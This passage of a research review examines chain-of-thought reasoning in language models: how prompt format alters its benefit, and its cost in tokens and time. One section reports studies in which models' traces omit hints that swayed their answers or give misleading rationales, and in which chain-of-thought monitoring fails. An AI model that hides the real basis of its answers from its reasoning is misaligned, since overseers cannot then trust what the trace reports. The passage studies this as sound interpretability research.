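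For Qwen3.6-27B, most of the change came from the reasoning condition, possibly because the worked examples showed only the question and the final answer, and the model reasoned less in imitation of them. Similarly, Qwen3-8B often left its thinking block empty when a prompt asked only for an answer. Comparing the length of the reasoning traces with and without examples would test this explanation.

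Removing the answer options from HiToM raised Qwen3-8B's gain from reasoning by 19.6 points. Answers with reasoning improved by 14.8 points, while direct answers became slightly worse. The token cap also complicates this result, because a model with no options to compare may write shorter traces and reach an answer before the cap.

These reversals come from individual models, and the studies may have highlighted them because they were striking. Sprague and colleagues found much more stable results across 14 models. Adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference to which tasks benefited from reasoning. The lack of a gain also wasn't limited to multiple-choice questions. Reasoning didn't help overall on MuSiQue, where models write short answers using facts from several passages.

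### Stable rankings of models

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, varied reasoning and format together on a much larger scale. They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. For each benchmark, they drew 24 prompt templates at random. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the separators and other surface features. Every model answered the same questions with and without reasoning under each template.

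They then ranked the models by their gains under each template. Two randomly chosen templates put 92–96% of model pairs in the same order. This is good evidence that some models benefit more than others regardless of the prompt's surface details, but it doesn't show that the size of the gain is stable. If one template gave three models gains of 30, 20 and 10 points and another gave them 15, 10 and 5, every gain would be halved but the ranking would be the same. All the templates asked for the answer in a box, so the result doesn't cover other answer formats.

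How Ariel and colleagues obtained the direct answer mattered more than the template. When they replaced a request for the answer alone with a prefilled answer box and a 16-token limit, about one in five pairs of models reversed order.

Hidden reasoning explains most of these reversals on the mathematics benchmarks. Across six wordings of the request on GSM8K, the share of replies longer than 16 tokens ranged from 33% to 100%. In every model whose share of long replies changed appreciably across four of these wordings, accuracy rose with that share. With the prefilled box, accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings. Wording can therefore change the measured gain just by changing how much hidden reasoning occurs.

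Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. On GSM8K, five examples that showed only questions and answers lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models were free to write at length, but raised it by 2.9 points with the prefilled box. The examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. They seem to have improved the models' direct answers but stopped many models from reasoning without being asked.

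### Is the gain shrinking in newer models?

In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton Generative AI Labs published *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. According to Sadanandan and Behzadan's summary, it argues that chain-of-thought prompts help newer models less and can even reduce performance on some tasks.

A smaller gain from the prompt may only mean that newer models already reason without being asked. An experiment by Ariel and colleagues shows how much this can matter, though it isn't a replication of the Wharton study. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its thinking mode off, on 398 questions from MATH-500 under eight templates.

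| Direct answer | Gain, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the answer alone | 2.7 | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| Prefilled box, at most 16 more tokens | 16.0 | 12.5 to 19.5 |

When asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions, so the smaller gain far understates how much written reasoning helps the model. It is still the right figure for someone deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. The larger gain may be somewhat too high, because starting a model's reply for it and cutting the reply short can disturb some models in other ways.

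Whether larger models gain more from written reasoning can also depend on the prompt format. Ariel and colleagues tested this in eight series of models, each from a single developer. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven series when the researchers asked for the answer alone, but in only four with the prefilled box. On BIG-Bench Hard, larger models gained more in six series when asked for the answer alone and in all eight with the prefilled box.

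### Does the cause change as well?

A change in the gain isn't enough to show that its cause has changed. Gong and colleagues argue, however, that answer options do change how a model reasons on HiToM. In the traces they examined, models with options tended to look for reasons to pick one of them, while models without options worked through the story in order. To test this, they hid the options until the model had to answer. Accuracy rose on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks. This comes close to a causal test, but the intervention also ended the thinking early if the model wrote "wait" too often. Stopping early alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 55.7%, so hiding the options can't explain all of the improvement.

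The causes of reasoning's effect on MedGemma-4B may also differ between the two formats. With worked examples in the prompt, reasoning reduced the share of questions on which the model chose A from 76.0% to 68.4%. Some of the 5.1-point gain may therefore come from weakening a preference for A that the examples had created, rather than from better medical reasoning. Without worked examples, reasoning strengthened the preference for A. But no intervention in either format separated the effect of an answer's position from that of its content, so this difference in causes remains a guess.

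The effect of fillers on Qwen3-235B reversed depending on the number of worked examples, which is firmer evidence that a format can change how a model responds to the same intervention. However, this evidence is about the small effects of filler, not the much larger gain from written reasoning.

Some evidence also suggests a shared cause. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B that is associated with reasoning. Several differently worded prompts that encourage reasoning activated this pattern on GSM8K. As a control, the researchers asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations. They conclude that the pattern tracks reasoning and not just the phrases that usually accompany it.

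Different prompts may therefore put this model into a similar state. But the researchers say the pattern is a better sign of a reasoning mode than of a correct answer. The same reasoning mode could still improve answers by producing intermediate values with one prompt format and by making the final answer better formatted with another.

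## Can reasoning text help without showing how the answer was reached?

A trace can help a model reach the right answer even if it is a wrong or incomplete account of how the model got there. A trace is useful if it makes a correct answer more likely, valid if its steps correctly derive the answer, and faithful if it reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. In the problem about a shop that has 5 boxes of 8 pens and sells 12 pens, a trace could have any one of these properties without the other two.

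| Property | Trace and answer | How the model got the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only | "7 × 3 = 21, 21 − 4 = 17", then 28 | It can't answer at once, but works out 28 internally while writing about another problem |
| Valid only | "5 × 8 = 40, 40 − 12 = 28", then 28 | It remembers the answer and would have given it without the trace |
| Faithful only | "5 × 8 = 45, 45 − 12 = 33", then 33 | It uses the mistaken 45, although it would have answered 28 directly |

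Accuracy experiments measure only usefulness. A reader or a program can check validity by comparing the steps with the problem. Faithfulness is the hardest to establish, because the answer and the text don't show what happened inside the model.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Many tests of faithfulness plant a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its trace doesn't mention the professor, researchers count the trace as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), as did Chen, Benton and colleagues in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso summarize both studies in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026). They report that models in the 2023 study gave convincing but misleading reasons for biased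 answers, and that models in the 2025 study revealed their use of the hints in less than 20% of samples.

These results show that the traces were incomplete, but not that they had no effect on the answers. A hint can change what the model writes, and the writing can then change the answer. For example, the model might write a one-sided case for B without mentioning the professor. A reader couldn't tell why the case was one-sided, but the model might not have answered B without writing it.

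Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first reproduced the earlier pattern. They gave three small Llama and Gemma models questions from three datasets with one of three hints: the professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option had traces that did not mention the hint.

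They then replaced these silent traces with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and the highest rate was 60%. Either the model had relied on something in those traces, or the dots disrupted it, as replacement text did in some of Garcia's tests.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance was nearly 90% for the Gemma model at k = 16. They take the rise with k as a sign that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. That is weak evidence, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces.

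### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let h be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let T₀ be the trace that the model writes without the hint, and T₁ the trace that it writes with it. Let p(h, T) be the probability of the hinted answer when the experimenter supplies trace T. Then, averaged over questions,

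direct effect = p(1, T₀) − p(0, T₀)

indirect effect = p(0, T₁) − p(0, T₀)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the hint out and inserts the trace the model wrote with it. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Probability of the hinted answer, in percent | Trace T₀ | Trace T₁ |
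|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 10 | 45 |
| Hint in the prompt | 30 | 80 |

The total effect is 70 points, from 10% to 80%. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 35. The remaining 15 points appear only when the hint and the trace it produced are both present, so the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this analysis to traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero in all nine combinations of small model and dataset. The direct effect was the larger of the two for Gemma on two datasets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the subtler black-squares hint. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode,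 however, the indirect effect was negative under the metadata hint, so its traces made the hinted answer less likely.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The judge model detected only 31% of the mentions of the hint, so some traces it labeled as not mentioning the hint probably did, and inserting such a trace puts the hint back into the prompt. A trace written under the hint may also state the hinted answer, which the model can copy. The indirect effect therefore shows that the trace influenced the answer, but not that the reasoning in it did.

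### When the model needs the trace

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that models leave important influences out of their written reasoning mainly when they could have answered without it. If so, written reasoning that the model needs should be more informative. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), using tasks such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. They used only cases where Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning.

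To measure the influence of one fact, such as the patient's sex, they removed it from the record and sampled at least a thousand new traces for most comparisons. If the model is right at rate p₁ with the fact and p₀ without it, then

smallest share of correct answers influenced by the fact = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the rates are 50% and 40%, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, the share was at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". Yet the model almost never used either as a reason in its traces, according to a judge model whose labels matched people's 93–95% of the time.

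To measure the direct effect for one of the conditions, Bürger and colleagues then took traces written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt while keeping the traces fixed, and forced an answer at the point where the model had settled on one. The direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through what the model wrote in the trace, perhaps by making some diagnoses more prominent, although the trace didn't name the cause. This is stronger evidence than the hint experiments that a trace can be both necessary and incomplete, but it covers only two facts and one model.

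### Answers settled before the trace

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that if a trace produces the answer, the model should commit to an answer during the trace, not before it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for earlier commitment in five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

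The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the last token before the trace. They separately averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored each new state by how closely it aligned with this direction, and used the score to predict the final answer. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

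| Task | Direct accuracy, % | Accuracy with reasoning, % | Gain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | +0.4 | 0.999 |
| Social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | −1.2 | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8 | 89.0 | +11.2 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | +24.2 | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning helped least, but even a predictable answer could depend on the trace. On the sports questions, the AUC for predicting the answer was 0.956, yet replacing the trace with dots changed 52% of the correct answers that Cox and colleagues tested. The models could apparently answer the anachronism questions without a trace, since dots changed at most 20% of any model's answers, but a misleading trace changed more than half of them in every model.

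Cox and colleagues also added the direction to the models' internal states as the models wrote. This reversed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Some of the steered traces contained invented facts. To support the claim that a sentence about Lionel Messi taking a free throw was plausible, one model wrote that he was a basketball player. In other traces, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow.

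The model may have invented facts to support an answer it already favoured, or the steering may have made it write a false premise from which it then reasoned. The second explanation seems to be ruled out in the cases where the premises were true and the conclusion was wrong. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help to separate these possibilities. Steering also had little success in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

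Whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace can vary even between addition and multiplication. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) put random content into GPT-4's traces. Accuracy on addition barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.4%, but on multiplication it fell from 81.6% to 4.0%. When they left the trace alone and suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, accuracy on addition fell to 82.6% and accuracy on multiplication did not fall. GPT-4 evidently needed its written steps for multiplication but not for addition.

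DeepSeek-R1 writes a long thinking passage and then a shorter visible solution. Fu and colleagues found that random content in the visible solution cut accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%, while random content in the thinking passage made almost no difference. The thinking passage could still be useful, because the intact solution already contained its results.

Looking inside the model doesn't fully settle the question either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the direct answer much more than removing the same number of other features. Some of the important features had no counterpart in the wording of the trace. The researchers treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness,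 but they included only questions where the two answers agreed. A large drop could therefore also mean that the model would have reached the same answer, in the same way, without writing anything.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Programs can rarely check reasoning in ordinary language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore used iGSM, which generates artificial school word problems and records how every quantity depends on the others. A program can then check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities and calculates correctly. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, always with valid traces, and tested it on problems with up to 23.

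At 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% of problems correctly, and only 0.5% of those correct answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. About half of these invalid traces contained no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

But most of the mistakes that the program could identify were harmless by luck. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 377 used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. The program couldn't parse another 352 traces, in at least one case because of a single undefined symbol. The 31.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model reached nearly a third of its correct answers by some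 hidden method, and a trace with a harmless mistake can still be useful and even faithful.

The model also calculated almost nothing the question didn't require, which Ye and colleagues had taken as a sign of planning. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps were ones the original question would have required. Some of the apparent planning was therefore a habit from training, although more than 90% of the traces still fitted the new question exactly.

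### Training on damaged traces

In the earlier scrambling experiments, the model read a damaged trace only when answering. Puduppully and colleagues instead trained separate models to write damaged traces themselves. For one kind of damage, they paired each problem with the trace from a different problem. For another, they shuffled the tokens within the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. None of these models ever wrote a valid trace. The table gives accuracy in percent.

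| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences barely hurt performance, even though it scrambled about 21% of the tokens. The early steps tend to be simple, and the later steps still repeat the values they need. With 30% shuffled, the model did much worse than with valid traces but far better than with none on problems of 15 or 20 operations, so the traces helped even though they were invalid.

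Swapped traces, by contrast, did not help in this experiment. Within the training range, the model trained on them scored 82% while writing about the wrong problem, but the model trained without traces scored 88%. Most problems in that range are short enough to solve without written steps. Beyond the training range, the swapped model scored 16–17%, barely more than the roughly 15% it would have got by always answering zero.

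Swapped traces did help in mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. On mazes of the type used in training, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. Adding correct traces to the training raised this to 79.9%, and adding swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On a second type of maze, swapped traces had a larger advantage over correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%), which held up when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start.

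Accuracy dipped when the training set mixed correct and swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than correct content. That is plausible for these mazes, since a model can learn to use its trace or to ignore its content, but mixed training does not reliably reinforce either approach.

It is less clear why the two tasks differ. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder word problems need more calculations in sequence, while an unfamiliar maze is a new arrangement of the same grid. The swapped logs may also have acted as filler, letting the maze model work on the path in parallel. The final path is a sequence of moves, so the model can do some of its work while writing the answer, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number. Neither study blocked the trace tokens from attending to the question, which would test whether the model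 used those tokens for computation.

Further training can also make answers more accurate while making traces less valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded the model trained on the second type of maze for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on the first type showed no such fall, so rewarding only the answer doesn't always make traces less valid.

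### From small models to large ones

Results from these small models show that a trace can be useful without being valid, but not how often this happens in large models. A model trained from scratch on mazes has seen the words of its trace only in maze logs, so they have no other meaning for it. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text in which "5 × 8 = 40" is followed by correct uses of 40. Training on swapped traces would therefore have to counteract an existing link between a step's content and the text that follows it.

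A large model can solve many more problems in a single pass, so it may not need a trace on a task where a small model does. Developers also train large models on many tasks at once, while the small models learned to write one fixed kind of trace for one task.

Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, the pretrained Qwen3-8B, on mazes, with the search logs written in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes it solved.

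| Training | Familiar type of maze | New type with long corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Paths alone | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 |

They describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but the main pattern did not reappear. Swapped traces gave no benefit over training on paths alone, while correct traces added 21 points on the new type of maze, and every correct path there came with a valid trace. On a third type, with open caves, both kinds of trace lowered accuracy, and swapped traces lowered it more. The high score without traces may mean that Qwen3 was previously trained on similar mazes. Even so, the only direct comparison with a larger pretrained model does not support the idea that swapped traces are as useful as correct ones.

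## What does the gain cost in tokens and time?

Whether or not a trace is faithful, the model has to write it, and that takes tokens and time. These are separate costs because a model reads in parallel but writes one token at a time. Roughly,

waiting time = time to first token + generated tokens × time per token

The "first token" includes hidden reasoning, so it may come long before the first word the user sees.

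In *EdgeReasoning*, Kubwimana and Huang (2025) fitted a more detailed version of this formula to models running on a small Nvidia computer of the kind used in robots. By their formula, a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 0.8 seconds to read 512 tokens and about 96 seconds to write 512.

The time per token also varies. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) timed Qwen3-1.7B on 64 MATH-500 problems, which took 71.1 seconds each with thinking and 14.6 without. The model wrote 40.5 tokens per second with thinking and 48.9 without. Thinking took nearly five times as long, and these speeds imply that it used about four times as many tokens.

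Handling many questions at once lowers the cost per token but slows each reply. When Kubwimana and Huang ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 questions at a time, each reply slowed from 44.0 to 21.2 tokens per second, but the cost of a million tokens fell from about 30 cents to 3. Waiting for a tool to respond can also add time without adding generated tokens, so total time is no longer proportional to tokens (*Timely Machine*, 2026).

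### What to count

OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, according to *Exstill* (2026), so counting only the visible text will understate the cost, possibly by a large amount. The requested token budget isn't a reliable measure of use either. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's requested budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased its use only from 535 to 1,267 by one estimate, and accuracy stayed at about 55%. The study still compared systems by requested budget because it found the provider's token counts unreliable.

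The count should also include retries, truncated runs and any calls that check or choose between answers. A model that repairs a trace after someone else edits it can be just as accurate as before but use more tokens. Rereading a trace also uses tokens. One method in *The Coupling Tax* passes unfinished traces to a second call that produces the answer. It generated 2,645 tokens per question, but the second call also had to read an average of 1,286 tokens of earlier reasoning.

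To compare the cost with the gain, an experimenter can calculate

tokens per additional correct answer = extra tokens per question / gain

with the gain written as a fraction. In an invented example, reasoning adds 800 tokens per question and raises accuracy by 5 points. On 100 questions, that is 80,000 tokens for five more correct answers, or 16,000 each. If one request in ten also fails after 2,000 tokens and has to be repeated, the average rises by 200 tokens per question and the price to 20,000.

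The number of tokens needed per additional correct answer is only as certain as the gain. If the 95% interval for the gain runs from 2 to 8 points, that number could be anywhere from 10,000 to 40,000. The average can also hide how little the end of the trace helps. If the first 300 tokens bring 4 of the 5 points, they use 7,500 tokens per additional correct answer, while the last 500 tokens bring one point and use 50,000. Every user waits for the extra 800 tokens, including the 95 in 100 whose result doesn't improve.

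### Accuracy as more of the trace is allowed

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy grows along a trace. The researchers took traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models, cut each trace at every tenth of its length, put each partial trace back into the prompt and closed the thinking block. They then took the most probable option letter as the answer, so even the shortest partial trace produced an answer.

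On GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, the models scored 30.8–42.3% with no trace and 49.0–73.1% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 40.4–50.4% and 61.1–79.4%, respectively. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace, perhaps partly because many traces state the answer there. However, 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond answers and 4–5% of the MMLU-Pro answers were right with no trace but wrong with the full trace.

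Reading off a single letter as the model's answer can also distort measured accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped in the last tenth of its curve. Ballon and colleagues traced the drop to the 27% of its traces that contained a formatting command for boxed answers, which pushed the model towards option A.

These curves don't provide a stopping rule, because nobody knows where the 60% point of a trace is until the model has finished it. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) instead limited the tokens while models were writing. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with half its usual reasoning tokens, compared with 53% when told to answer without reasoning. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens.

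Many of the failures may be missing answers, because Su and colleagues describe no separate step that makes a model answer when it reaches the limit. They suggest instead that incomplete reasoning misleads some models. DeepSeek may have reasoned in its visible reply, because 53% is surprisingly high for direct answers to AIME problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.0% without a trace in the masking experiment by Chen and colleagues.

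*The Coupling Tax* gives a formula that shows how much the treatment of unfinished traces matters. If a share F of traces finish within the cap,

accuracy = F × accuracy of finished traces + (1 − F) × accuracy of unfinished traces

With a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its reasoning traces on GSM8K, and 99.0% of those were correct. The unfinished 62.6% scored 31.8% because the scoring program took the last number in the text when it found no marked answer. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. If the program had marked every unfinished trace wrong, accuracy would have been 37.0%.

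### Stopping when the work is done

A stopping rule can also depend on what the model has written so far. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, trained a small detector to detect from a model's internal states when it has reached a correct solution and is only repeating or rechecking it. When the detector fires, the program cuts the text back to the end of an earlier sentence or line and adds a cue for the final answer.

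Across five models and five benchmarks, the method shortened the output by 28–77%. Accuracy was at least as high as in ordinary runs in 22 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations, and none showed a statistically significant loss. The researchers then tested on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B whether any cut of the same size would have worked as well. All the conditions below use the same answer cue.

| Where the trace ends | Change in accuracy, in points |
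|---|---|
| At its usual end | −0.5 to +1.4 |
| Where the detector stops it | +0.3 to +9.5 |
| At a fixed point, keeping the same share | −15.0 to −4.8 |
| At a random point, keeping the same share | −19.6 to −7.2 |

Cuts made without looking at the content did much more harm, so the savings depend on where the trace ends as well as how long it is. The cue can't explain the improvement, because adding it to the full trace gave the model a similar chance to answer but barely changed accuracy. This comparison was needed because ordinary runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and stopping early might have helped just by getting an answer out before the limit.

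The reported lengths leave out the discarded tokens, which average 25–45 per stopped reply. They also leave out the trial answers that Dynasor, a rival method, repeatedly requests from the model. This second omission is larger, because the tr

ial answers add 24–31% to Dynasor's token count. Wang and colleagues measured waiting time on two models, including all of their own method's overhead, and found that it fell by 20–70%.

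### One long trace or several short ones

Instead of one long trace, a model could use the same number of tokens to write several shorter replies, with the most common answer taken as final (majority voting). *The Coupling Tax* tested this with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

| Method | Cap per reply | Average tokens in total | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, thinking off | 4,096 | 684 | 68.6 |
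| One reply, thinking on | 4,096 | 2,567 | 71.0 |
| Vote of five, thinking off | 512 | 1,970 | 57.0 |
| Vote of five, thinking off | 1,024 | 2,685 | 76.6 |

With the higher cap, the vote beat the single thinking reply by 5.6 points and used about 5% more tokens. Compared with one reply with thinking off, each additional correct answer took about 25,000 tokens with the vote and 78,000 with thinking. The 78,000 figure is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of only 12 questions out of 500. With the lower cap, the vote did worse than a single reply, presumably because many replies were too short to reach an answer.

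The replies in the better vote averaged over 500 tokens each, enough for a worked solution, so this comparison was between several short pieces of reasoning and one long one. It doesn't show that direct answers beat reasoning. The 4,096-token cap also cut off many thinking traces on the harder problems, and a higher cap might have favoured thinking.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, compared reasoning with votes among answers that really were direct. The task was to look up the numbers assigned to a list of words and keep a running total. They sampled enough direct answers from Gemma 3 12B to match the average token count of its step-by-step replies. Voting helped slightly, but it did much worse than step-by-step reasoning and worse than a larger model answering directly. This fits the theory of sequential depth, because sampling more direct answers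 doesn't let the model carry out a longer chain of calculations in any one of them.

Long reasoning also beat voting on olympiad mathematics in *Reasoning Cache* (2026). A model that reasoned in many rounds was more accurate with one run of 256,000 tokens than with a vote among 16 runs of 16,000 tokens each. Voting seems most useful when a short trace often reaches the right answer, and long traces when the problem needs more steps than a short trace can hold.

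Matching token counts isn't enough for a fair comparison with a larger model, because the larger model uses more computation per token. On Kubwimana and Huang's hardware, a 14-billion-parameter model took 0.187 seconds per token and a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.024, so the smaller model could write nearly eight tokens for each one the larger model wrote. Money is often a better common unit. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that most earlier comparisons instead counted tokens, samples or arithmetic operations, and that few included the resources used to choose between answers.

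### How a time limit changes the choice

Generating replies in parallel uses more tokens but adds little waiting time. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) explains that waiting time depends on the longest parallel thread, so a vote takes about as long as its slowest reply.

The next table combines accuracy figures from *The Coupling Tax* with an invented speed of 50 tokens per second. It shows the best of three methods on MATH-500: one reply with thinking off, one reply with thinking on, and the vote of five replies capped at 1,024 tokens each. The calculation excludes the time to the first token and assumes that running five replies at once doesn't slow them down.

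| Time limit | Replies written one after another | Five replies written at once |
|---|---|---|
| 41 seconds | Thinking off, 68.4% | Vote, 76.6% |
| 82 seconds | Thinking on, 71.0% | Vote, 76.6% |
| 103 seconds | Vote, 76.6% | Vote, 76.6% |

At 41 seconds, the thinking reply would have scored 54.8%. If the five replies run one after another, they take 54 seconds on average, but a strict limit has to allow for all five reaching their caps. If they run in parallel, the vote needs at most 21 seconds and is the best choice at every limit in the table. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found a similar advantage on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where parallel replies without thinking were more accurate than replies with thinking and cut the waiting time to one-ninth.

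The best model can also depend on the time limit. Kubwimana and Huang found that, on 150 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.8% in an average of 0.6 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 61.7% in 143 seconds, and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 80.6% in 207 seconds. A robot that has to avoid an obstacle can't wait for either reasoning model, and even a user with two minutes would do best with Qwen2.5-7B. Because the models differ, the gaps in accuracy don't measure how much reasoning improves any one of them.

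### Cost and cause

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained models to write a short sequence of specially added tokens instead of reasoning in words. The models performed about as well as with ordinary reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. This saving doesn't show why the method works. The new tokens might store intermediate results, or they might be filler that allows the model more computation before it answers. The training might also have improved the models' direct answers. Swapping the special tokens between questions would help separate these explanations, because filler should work equally well after a swap.

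Ballon and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ordinary traces, replacing each one with other text of the same length. Real traces raised accuracy by 18.1–33.1 points over no trace. Random tokens changed it by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and traces from other questions by −18.4 to +3.0. The real and replacement traces had the same number of tokens, so the difference in accuracy came from their content, which a token count does not measure.

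The tokens and time used for a gain don't show that reasoning produced it. The 5-point gain in the invented example would take the same tokens and time if it came only from direct answers that the scorer failed to parse.

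## What experiment would show whether the benefit transfers?

Most experiments that separate the possible causes of the gain from written reasoning used a single prompt format. Ariel and colleagues compared 24 templates per benchmark but measured only the gain. To test whether the gain and its cause both transfer across formats, researchers have to vary the reasoning trace and the format on the same questions. They also need an open-weight model so that they can read, cut and replace the traces.

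### Six trace conditions

The laboratory picks a few task families, such as arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and factual questions, and writes new questions for each so that the model can't have memorised the answers. It then asks every question in every format under six conditions:

- direct answer: the reply already begins with an answer cue, which the model completes
- own trace: the model writes a trace, and a program adds the same answer cue
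- own trace without its final answer statement: the saved trace, with a neutral sentence in place of the statement
- length-matched filler: as many filler tokens as the saved trace contains
- another question's trace: a trace that the model wrote for a different question in the same family and format, also without its final answer statement
- resampled steps: the saved trace up to a chosen step, then a different step from the same model and a fresh continuation

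All six end in a forced answer after the same cue, so the form of the answer can't differ between them. The laboratory should use several kinds of filler and several neutral sentences, because both can have effects of their own.

As in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, the resampled condition also needs fresh continuations from the original step. With 30 formats, 50 questions per format, one resampled step per question, and 20 continuations each for the original and alternative steps, this condition requires 60,000 continuations per task family. Because that takes a lot of compute, the laboratory would probably run the condition on a small random subset.

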